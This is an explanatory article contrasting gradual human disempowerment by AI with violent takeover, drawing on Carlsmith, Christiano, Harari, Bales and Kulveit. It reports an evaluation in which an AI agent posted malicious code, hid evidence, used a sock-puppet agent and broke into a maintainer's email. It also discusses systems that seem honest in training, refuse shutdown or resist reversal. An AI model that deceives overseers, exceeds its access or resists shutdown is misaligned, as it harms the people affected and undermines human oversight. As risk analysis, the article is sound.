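# Loss of Human Agency and Comprehension as an AI Risk Distinct from Violent Takeover

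## What does it mean to lose agency or comprehension?

Loss of human agency and comprehension is a proposed risk of artificial intelligence (AI) in which people stop directing or stop understanding the institutions and technologies they depend on, without any AI system having attacked or overthrown anyone. For example, a bank might let software rank its loan applications, and a ministry might let software draft its rules, until some years later nobody at either can do the work unaided or explain it. Some researchers argue that such steps could add up to a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, which they call gradual disempowerment. This is a prediction, and the effects researchers have observed so far are smaller in scale, such as people relying on a score when they should be considering the details of a case.

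Companies already list this risk under various names. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a definition in which humans delegate key decisions to AI, with possible results ranging from feeling disempowered to losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life. But feeling disempowered is different from losing an ability, because someone can feel fully in charge of a decision that would have come out the same without them. The terms therefore need more careful definitions than a risk catalogue gives them.

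The question has become more practical with the arrival of AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out with software tools under little supervision. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, in tests by the evaluation nonprofit METR, recent models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. Agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue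 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Agency, authority and influence

Agency is the practical ability of people, alone or through institutions, to choose goals, influence outcomes and reverse decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines the related idea of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, which people want but do not control.

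A person's agency is hard to measure. Earlier work on AI agents used a quantity from information theory called empowerment, the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states of their surroundings. Roughly, it measures how many distinguishable effects the person can bring about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that this number has no clear meaning in terms of reaching goals. Someone with a thousand switches that each turn a lamp a slightly different colour would score well but have hardly any power. The paper instead bases its metric on the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whether or not the person holds them now, so people can lose agency even while all their current wishes are met. For example, a household may love everything its automated grocery order delivers, and only discover that it can no longer change the order when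 its tastes change.

Agency also belongs to a particular person or group. Chin and colleagues argue that any claim about control must state who has it and at what level, since an employee can lose control of a task while the firm keeps control of its strategy. They also say that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. One of their examples is courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence.

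Within an organisation, formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. Effective influence is the difference a person's judgement makes to what happens, whatever their formal authority. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew nearly the same distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separating the right to decide from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. Factors such as overload and urgency affect how much real authority subordinates have, and when a subordinate gains real authority, the superior loses some control. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, but the basic idea could also apply when the better-informed party is an AI system.

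Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply the distinction to research teams that include AI. Whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the person in charge can shape the decision without having the right to approve it. On their account, human approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

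### A loan officer in four stages

Suppose a loan officer has the right to approve or refuse each application in a batch of 100. The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the distinction.

At stage one she works alone. She reads the payslips, phones an employer when something looks odd, and decides each case using her own judgement. Each file takes her 30 minutes, so the batch takes 50 hours.

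At stage two, the bank's software prints a credit score on each file. She still reads the documents, but she starts from the score, and her time falls to 15 minutes. In 15 cases, she decides differently from what the score suggests. Real people also anchor on scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes participants whose decisions became no more accurate when they had an algorithm's score, and in some conditions the racial disparity widened. The influence of a score can also fade, as in a 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in the same work, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

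At stage three, the officer opens a ranked list in which the software has marked the top 60 applications "approve" and the rest "refuse". Each decision takes effect unless she changes it and writes down why. She spends three minutes on each file she reads, mostly those near the cut-off, and changes five decisions. The same model produced this list and the scores at stage two. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the same shift in general terms: recommendations that staff could once question become default assignments that they must justify overriding, and the system's influence in the organisation can grow without any change in its technical capabilities.

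At stage four, a single screen shows all 100 answers above a button that approves them together. The officer spends 20 minutes on the batch, or 12 seconds a file, and changes one answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case approval degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Zheng and colleagues call such a checkpoint ceremonial and point out that others may hold the approver responsible for outcomes she could not meaningfully control.

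The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of the officer's influence, because if the software were excellent, careful and careless officers would both rarely overrule it. So suppose that from stage two onwards the bank also plants ten wrong recommendations, based on misread incomes, in each batch and counts how many she corrects.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Right to decide | Review time per file | Answers changed, of 100 | Planted errors caught, of 10 |
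|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alone | Officer | 30 minutes | No recommendation to change | None planted |
| 2. With an AI score | Officer | 15 minutes | 15 | 8 |
| 3. Ranked list with default answers | Officer | 3 minutes | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Bulk approval | Officer | 12 seconds | 1 | 0 |

The column for the right to decide is the same at every stage, so an auditor who asked only who signs the loans would find no change. The last column shows how much that signature still matters.

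A bank doesn't have to go down this path, and some of the remedies are cheap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several, including making the officer record her own judgement before she sees the recommendation, and requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The bank's managers may have lost nothing by stage four, since they chose the software and can change the cut-off at any time. But applicants have lost a way to influence the decision. At stage one an applicant could change the officer's mind by bringing in a letter from a new employer, whereas at stage four nobody has time to read it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight concentrate too much on the operator and should also address whether the person subject to a decision has room to understand, question and reshape it.

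### Three dimensions of understanding

Comprehension is people's ability to explain a claim or system, including its assumptions, methods and limits. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) treat comprehension as one of three dimensions of human understanding, which they use as groundwork for a test of which research tasks people should delegate to AI. The other two are critical assessment, the ability to challenge a claim and reject it when necessary, and capability retention, a community's ability to keep exercising the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

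Agency and comprehension can fail separately. Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors still use lithium without a complete account of how it works, which is a gap in comprehension. Yet researchers can test the drug in clinical trials and abandon it if it fails, without relying on an AI system as an intermediary.

A hospital could be unable to assess a triage model critically even if its statisticians can explain exactly how the model works and its nurses can still sort patients by hand. If the vendor claims a two per cent error rate but withholds the records behind that figure, the staff cannot test the claim.

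A firm of structural engineers might let one AI system produce all its load calculations. The engineers can follow each calculation, say what it assumes and send back a bad one, but they lack retained capability. If the supplier withdrew the system, they could no longer produce a design in a usable time, because checking a solution takes less skill than finding one.

Heidari and Mohseni expect over-reliance on AI to erode people's ability to assess results critically and to work without AI more readily than it erodes their comprehension. This is plausible, since software that produces a result can often explain it too, while the habit of doubting that explanation and the skill to work without the software come only from practice. They also treat understanding as collective, so no single person has to understand everything, provided that the understanding is spread among human members of a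 community who can question one another and who teach newcomers.

### Why agency and comprehension can separate

A factory worker who can stop a robot arm by pressing a red button has control over it, even if she has no idea how its software plans its movements. Bank staff can be in the opposite position. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management, found that in its finance cases the system had authority over the consequential decision, while employees remained responsible for explaining it to customers. An employee might explain a refusal perfectly but have no way to change it.

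Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, explain why a person can have agency or comprehension without the other. Their conditions for effective oversight include causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference, and epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation to act well. Someone who understands everything but can change nothing is only an observer. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, which only appear to give a person causal power. Even a working button may be of little use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's capability, which includes permission, skill and willingness, from whether the intervention is feasible. A loan officer may have the right to halt the queue and still not do it, because halting it would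 delay a hundred house purchases.

Agency and comprehension can be separated only up to a point. Sterz and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, and how much is enough depends on how visible a failure would be. The factory worker needs to understand very little because she can see the arm swing the wrong way. A credit model that wrongly refuses one good applicant in twenty gives no such sign, so the people in charge of it would need to understand a fair amount to know there was something to stop.

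### Reversible loss, permanent loss and reliance on experts

Many losses of agency are reversible. The bank at stage four could remove the default answers, hire more officers and go back to reading files. It would need some staff who still knew how to judge an application, and it would have to stay in business while giving slower answers than its competitors. If either condition fails, reversing the loss becomes harder but still far from impossible.

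A loss is permanent when no realistic way back remains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the systems they use, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment would require losing these as well. At the scale of all humanity, such a loss could be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an endpoint of this kind, alongside extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse, and they allow that humanity could survive and even prosper in that state. Whether prosperous people without influence would have lost *most* of their potential depends on how much one values self-government.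 It is also very hard to show from present evidence that a loss is permanent. A researcher can show that a bank's officers have stopped catching errors, but showing that nobody could ever restore their role requires predicting that every future attempt would fail.

Ordinary reliance on experts is different again, and everyone does it. Heidari and Mohseni concede that few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives the example of a sailor who is not disempowered by giving up celestial navigation for GPS. Heidari and Mohseni argue that when individuals gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. AI can take over a task without any human retaining that understanding. They also report the philosopher Ortmann's opposing view that relying on AI requires only established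 reliability.

A house valuation shows how the two positions differ. A loan officer who accepts a surveyor's figure has not inspected the roof herself, but the bank can ask the surveyor how he reached it, hold him liable for negligence and send a second surveyor. If the figure comes from a model that nobody at the bank, the vendor or the regulator can explain, the bank can still compare a few thousand of the model's valuations with later sale prices. Ortmann would require only a good enough record. Heidari and Mohseni would also let the bank use the figure, but they would consider it verified and not yet understood.

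## How does this differ from a violent takeover?

The better-known account of how people could lose control to AI is a violent takeover, in which AI systems seize control through force, sabotage or another decisive hostile act. The loan officer, by contrast, loses her influence even though nobody at the bank set out to sideline her and the software that ranks her files has no plans of its own. Either way, people would end up unable to direct their own affairs, but the two accounts rest on different assumptions about AI systems, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

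Both worries are older than modern AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces them to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the science of control and communication, warned against giving machines purposes that differ from what people intend.

### The argument for takeover

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the case for takeover into six claims about the years up to 2070. With the labels that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives them, they are:

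1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
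4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, which Carlsmith puts at more than a trillion dollars in total.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of six conditional probabilities. If each were 60 per cent, the product would be about 5 per cent, and if each were 70 per cent, it would be about 12 per cent. Carlsmith estimated about 5 per cent in April 2021 and had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

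The claim about power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all try to secure money, computing power and a way to stay switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts the result with an industrial accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or work against the people attempting to contain it, as a power-seeking system would.

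Some takeovers that fit Carlsmith's six claims would involve little bloodshed, because a system could gain power by earning money, persuading officials or breaking into computers. In every takeover that fits the claims, though, AI systems impose the loss of power on people. Carlsmith says he does not assume that humans should always keep power, and a society that knowingly handed over some decisions would fall outside his argument.

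Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that takeover follows. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Someone who predicts takeover therefore has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept a permanent catastrophe to get it. Small errors in their goals are not enough to show this, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad also thinks that language models understand human wishes too well to make the crude mistakes in older thought experiments. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and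 gave sensible moral reasons.

That exchange shows what a model writes in conversation, which is weak evidence about what an agent does when people get in the way of its task. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. So the ability to explain why deception is wrong doesn't prevent a model from deceiving people. But this agent was trying to finish a task, and Thorstad's point is that this is very far from disempowering humanity.

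The argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on alignment being difficult or on AI systems seeking power. Even if Thorstad turned out to be right about AI systems' goals, the loan officer would be no better off. However, defenders of the gradual account, unlike Carlsmith, have to explain why people whose AI systems work as intended would keep handing over decisions until they could no longer take them back.

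### Harari's argument without a robot army

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued for years that people are preparing for the wrong danger. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview from 2018, he called the film plot in which robots try to kill everyone "a very comforting myth", because it tells people that nobody could do a better job than they do. He found it far more frightening that machines might make better decisions. His essays and interviews suggest an argument with four premises:

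1. Earlier tools could not make decisions or invent ideas.
2. AI can do both.
3. Whoever makes a society's decisions and invents its ideas holds power in it.
4. People will let AI do this, because its recommendations will on average be better than their own choices.

If all four are true, AI could come to hold power over people without a robot army.

The first two premises come from Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble. Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible, but it could not write a new commentary on it or a new holy book, and AI can. Harari bases the premise about power on history. According to Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's 2024 book, he regards the story as the first information technology and thinks people have often built large networks by spreading fictions. If so, a machine that can write compelling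 new stories could change what holds those networks together.

The premise that earlier tools made no decisions is slightly too strong. A thermostat decides when to light the boiler, and algorithms traded shares long before today's language models. But software can now make a wider range of decisions. Anthropic's newest models have designed working electronic devices from scratch, which supports Harari's claim about invention. Robinson objects that AI only simulates thought. That may be true, but a working device is equally useful either way.

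The weakest premise in Harari's argument is that making decisions and inventing ideas brings power. Referees make decisions and novelists invent ideas, but neither rule anyone. Decisions bring power only when other people cannot overrule them, or in practice never do. Harari's argument must therefore also assume that this is true of AI's decisions, and most of his disagreement with his critics is about that assumption.

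### What Harari's critics say

One criticism is that AI remains a tool of whoever owns it. The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing on Econlib in 2023, took Harari's warning seriously but was at least as worried about "the tyrants who would use" the robots. Harari had proposed that governments require safety tests for AI, as they do for medicines. Lemieux replied that state control could end with governments turning AI against disobedient citizens, and that it would be safer to leave the technology in many hands. He also thought artificial minds were unlikely to advance quickly, a prediction that has not held up well.

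Harari's short answer in the guest essay is that AI "isn't a tool" because it is an agent. This doesn't settle much, since an employee is also an agent and still works for the firm. *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* (林, April 2026) reports a better answer from Harari, that AI with only narrow skills can gain influence through the daily routines of large organisations, such as payroll, contracts and data handling. Once outsiders cannot see how those routines work, they find it harder to hold anyone to account for the results. The owners would keep their formal authority but depend on the software for the information they need to exercise that authority.

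Harari also partly agrees with critics like Lemieux. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces an interview in which he explains why humanity should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. If those companies stay in charge of their systems, a few people gain agency while most people lose it. That would be a serious loss, but humans would still hold power, and familiar remedies such as competition law might help, though they would do much less about systems that nobody directs.

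Another criticism is that Harari overrates machine persuasion. Lemieux quotes his claim that AI could form intimate relationships with people and use them to change their opinions. A commenter on the article answered that attention is scarcer than text, since millions of people already produce political content for free, and that a bot has no obvious way to start a conversation with someone who ignores unknown callers. Lemieux replied that numbers matter, and asked what would happen if a hundred million bots began arguing for the same conspiracy theory. Another commenter pointed to text-message scams, in which fraudsters spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust. Chatbots could do that work cheaply and remember everything the victim had told them.

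According to Robinson, Harari cites a study in which people recognized disinformation written by humans but believed disinformation written by AI. Experiments would have to determine how strong such effects are. Whatever they show, this criticism affects only part of Harari's argument, because software that ranks loan applications or pays invoices changes what happens without persuading anyone.

Harari has a harder time showing that influence amounts to control. Newspapers, priests and advertisers all influence people who remain free to ignore them, and advice from an algorithm looks similar. In the Nautilus interview he answers that authority can shift without anyone deciding to transfer it. He says people who follow Google Maps for a couple of years lose their own sense of the city, so "theoretically you still have authority" while in practice the algorithm has it. But the driver still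 chooses the destination and can buy a paper map, so the example is weak evidence of control. Harari also welcomes self-driving cars, which he thinks could prevent perhaps 90 per cent of traffic accidents. His answer is more convincing for the other decisions he mentions, such as what to study, whom to marry and whom to vote for, because there the algorithm would be helping to choose people's goals.

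Robinson also notes that democracies spread information and decisions among many people, which makes it harder for an AI system to gain control everywhere. This protection depends on those people thinking independently, and it would be much weaker if thousands of separate offices took advice from the same few models.

Harari does not rule out hostile machines. In his guest essay, he calls AI a "new super-predator", and the headline of an interview by Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, quotes him as saying it "could be a great manipulative psychopath". In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he says that fascism isn't the worst case, because "Fascism is still human". At the same London event, 林 reports, he said that the public still has time to choose how AI develops. He therefore holds that AI would not need force to gain power, which leaves open that it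 might use some.

### Slow failure, abrupt failure and collapse

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow failure, which he calls "going out with a whimper", and an abrupt one, which he calls "going out with a bang".

The slow failure starts because trial and error works well only for goals that people can measure quickly. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It cannot use the same method to help Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes quickly measurable goals much easier to pursue, so institutions drift towards them. For example, a police force that optimises for fewer complaints might at first prevent more crime, but later find it easier to hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Investors might own shares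 in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something.

For a while, people notice such problems and fix them with better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people have to automate the fixes as well, and the automated systems also optimize for measurable goals. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

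The abrupt failure involves systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system has good reason to perform well, since that gets it deployed. Selecting for systems that seem honest would then also select for those that are good at seeming honest. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he gives reasons for both hope and fear. If they existed, they would make themselves useful at first, but their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, leaving people with powerful systems they could not get rid of.

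Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large-scale, typically caused by one superintelligent system that can reach every important part of society without effective checks. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each cause limited damage, mostly within particular sectors. These harms spread and interact until society is so fragile that one more shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

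Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and states watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. This argument is only partly convincing, because the same connections also make it easier for countries to help each other, and the world recovered from Covid-19. The scenario shows how a collapse might happen but gives no reason to think one is likely.

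Accumulative risk also differs from gradual disempowerment. Everyone would notice the blackouts and wars Kasirzadeh describes, but under gradual disempowerment a society could lose its influence while it remains orderly, the electricity stays on and incomes rise.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares sudden and gradual loss of control more formally. Sudden loss involves a single competent AI system and a direct chain of cause and effect. Gradual loss is unintentional and comes from many agents whose actions interact in ways that are hard to trace. Chin's analogy for sudden loss is the 1973 military coup in Chile, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. The analogy for gradual loss is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share indices fell and rebounded within half an hour, briefly erasing almost a trillion dollars in value.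 The crash is an odd example of gradual loss because it happened so quickly, but it followed years in which trading had moved to algorithms, so it does show how dependence that builds slowly can lead to a fast failure.

| | Violent takeover | Gradual loss of agency and comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and intent | AI systems that seek power against people's wishes | Many people, firms and states, none of whom intend the overall result |
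| Speed | Abrupt, perhaps after long preparation | Years or decades |
| Means | Force, sabotage, hacking, deception | Delegation, competition, persuasion, dependence |
| Need for a misaligned AI | Yes | Disputed |
| Visibility | Hidden beforehand, obvious once it happens | Single steps are easy to see, but their sum is not |
| Point of no return | When people can no longer defeat the systems or switch them off | No clear moment; taking decisions back slowly becomes too costly |
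| End state | Extinction, or survival under the control of AI systems | People survive and may prosper, but have little influence |

Writers disagree about whether the gradual scenario needs a misaligned AI. Harari's argument works even if all software does exactly what its owners ask. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as described by Chin and colleagues, similarly argue that incentives could pull economies, cultures and states away from what people want. In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, by contrast, the slow failure results from not solving intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what the people they act for want. Someone who expects engineers to solve that problem can therefore dismiss Christiano's slow failure, but can't dismiss Harari's argument on the same grounds.

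### Which kinds of power people could lose

Even if AI systems did become very powerful, people would not necessarily become powerless. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, examines this step, which he thinks writers on takeover have neglected. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things they would not otherwise do. The word "illegitimate" matters, because a good basketball coach also has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit.
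- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

AI systems can gain power without humans losing it. Bales distinguishes power *over* someone, which comes at that person's expense, from power *to* do things, which need not. If a researcher cures cancer, the discovery may make her rich while it makes other people healthier, and everyone can do more than before. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power to do things, but showing that they would get it at people's expense requires further argument.

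AI systems might use force to obtain human labour or to stop people from interfering. This would make sense only if they were strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that human labour was worthless to them and human resistance harmless. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. Force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often find it cheaper to buy from each other than to invade, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from humans and from the other AI systems on their side.

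Systems that don't aim to control people could also harm them by taking resources they need. How much the systems took would depend on their goals. A trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute needs very few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

Bales concluded in 2024 that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power was still speculative. Since then, the evidence about AI capability has changed more than the evidence about AI goals. AI agents can now finish tasks that take a human expert a week, but Thorstad observed in 2026 that no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal comes close to the insatiable ambition that the worst outcomes require.

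This conclusion applies to takeover and does not carry over directly to gradual disempowerment. At the start of his paper, Bales mentions that AI might make the world too complex for people to understand and shape. He counts this as a form of disempowerment but does not analyse it. In a footnote, he also sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. Gradual disempowerment consists largely of these two possibilities. Bales does not argue that they are likely, but they don't obviously require the extreme AI power that he thinks radical takeover requires.

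His categories still help describe where a slow process could end. People might lose their say over civilisation while keeping comfortable lives, which would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation. In one of his examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Other writers call it relative disempowerment when people's share of influence shrinks while their living standards hold or rise, and absolute disempowerment when people can no longer secure basic needs or affect outcomes at all.

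### When dependence makes a seizure easier

Suppose a country lets AI systems run its electricity grid, and after ten years nobody in the control rooms can balance supply and demand by hand. If the systems go on working as intended, the operators have gradually lost agency without a takeover. But if the systems refuse an order to shut down, the operators cannot replace them without cutting off the country's power. If the grid company had kept enough trained staff, the same refusal would have led to a week of disruption and a lawsuit against the supplier.

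*What failure looks like* describes a military version of this case. As armies and government offices automate, their leaders come to depend on complicated systems to carry out their orders. One day a commander finds that an order has no effect. The leaders may try to respond, but any response has to go through the same systems. Christiano calls such events "bloodless revolutions".

He returned to the subject on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he imagined people delegating the world's work to the AI equivalent of 100 billion employees. He argued that they could not later reverse this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AI systems could stop them from trying. The first obstacle is ordinary dependence, like that of a firm that cannot leave its software supplier, while the second requires AI systems that would resist.

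These mixed cases make Bales's argument less reassuring. An AI would need enormous capabilities to conquer a society that runs its own power stations, factories and armies, but much less to take over one that has already handed these to AI systems. Bales himself lists, as one of the claims that matter for takeover, that people may voluntarily hand over substantial power.

Without any hostile system, the operators in the control room would still lose their skills and influence, and Christiano's police force would still drift towards hiding crime. The chain of automation failures could still happen, but it would be an accident, and people could rebuild afterwards without an adversary. If society did not depend on AI, the gradual loss would not happen, and a hostile system would have to defeat people who could manage without it. Hostile intent and dependence are therefore separate causes, even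 though a single history could contain both. The distinction is much less useful for classifying whole scenarios, especially since a hostile system waiting for its chance would look just like a helpful one.

Separating the two causes also helps in choosing remedies. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central controls on advanced AI development, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor their own sector and share data about emerging problems. Trained staff in the control room would help against both hostile systems and dependence, whereas a more obedient AI would mostly help against hostile systems.

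It is unclear how much time the slow process has, because estimates of the risk of an AI takeover vary enormously. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, he said in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These are one expert's judgements. Carlsmith first put the risk for the whole period up to 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

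According to Wells, Christiano defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count the outcome as a takeover even if nobody did. The definition doesn't specify how this situation comes about, so it would also cover a society that reached it through delegation rather than violence.

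The warning also fits his 2019 claim that very fast progress would make the outcome look more like the stereotypical sudden takeover. If he is right about the next three years, dependence will have little time to do harm by itself and will matter mainly because it makes a seizure of power easier. If powerful AI takes decades to spread through society, people could lose most of their influence before any system tried to take it.

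## How could handing decisions to AI weaken people's influence?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how people could slowly lose influence. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people, and that AI could end that dependence. The paper reports no experiment, so it matters which of its claims describe the present and which are predictions.

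### The six claims

| | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, states and other large institutions broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will. | Empirical |
| 2 | Two things keep them in line: people's deliberate actions, such as voting, and the institutions' reliance on human work and thought. | Empirical |
| 3 | If institutions rely less on people, people will have less power to steer them, and the results might drift from what people want. | Prediction; carries the conclusion |
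| 4 | Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Prediction |
| 5 | Institutions depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. | Empirical about the links, a prediction about their effect |
| 6 | If institutions drift far enough, especially together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe. | Prediction; carries the conclusion |

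Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions broadly produce what people want, not that institutions are just or satisfy everyone. A reader who thinks governments already ignore most voters might reject even this claim, but would also have less reason to believe that a government's need for its citizens protects them.

The argument depends most on the claim that people lose influence as institutions need them less. That claim is conditional on AI replacing most human work, which Kulveit and colleagues argue for separately, outside the six claims. Their wording also becomes more confident. They write that institutions that rely less on people "might" drift, but that a large enough drift would "likely" disempower everyone. Much of the support for this stronger conclusion has to come from the links between institutions, because without them a healthy state could repair a failing economy.

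### Explicit and implicit control

People exercise explicit control over an institution when they deliberately try to steer it, for example by voting, going on strike, boycotting a company or choosing an employer whose work they approve of.

Implicit control requires no such intention. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. A customer can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas work for their own reasons, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it because someone pays her for her work. States also have a self-interested reason to look after people. A government that let its schools and hospitals collapse would soon have fewer skilled workers to tax and fewer healthy recruits, even if it never held an election.

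Much explicit control depends on implicit control. A strike works because the employer can't easily replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts in proportion to what the boycotters used to spend. If AI systems could do the strikers' jobs, the workers would still have the right to strike, but striking would achieve little. Voting depends less directly on people's work, so it has a better chance of surviving if that work is no longer needed.

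Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because they have never seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes their claim hard to test. Every economy so far has needed human workers, so researchers can only study partial cases, such as governments funded mostly by oil.

### Why firms would hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would push firms to replace people. The bank with the loan officer can illustrate all of them.

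**Competition.** Suppose the bank's officers still read every file, while a rival lets software approve loans within a minute. If the rival's loans go bad no more often, it can charge less and answer sooner, and the slower bank loses borrowers. Its managers might have to give up human judgement even if they value it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen with investment and supply chains. The pressure is weaker where customers will pay extra to deal with a person, or where mistakes cost so much that close oversight pays for itself.

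**AI programs are easy to copy.** A loan officer needs years of training, and the bank loses her skill when she retires. If a program can do her job, the bank can run another thousand copies for the price of the computing power, at any hour and in any country. Investors therefore have reason to prefer firms that can grow by copying programs instead of training people.

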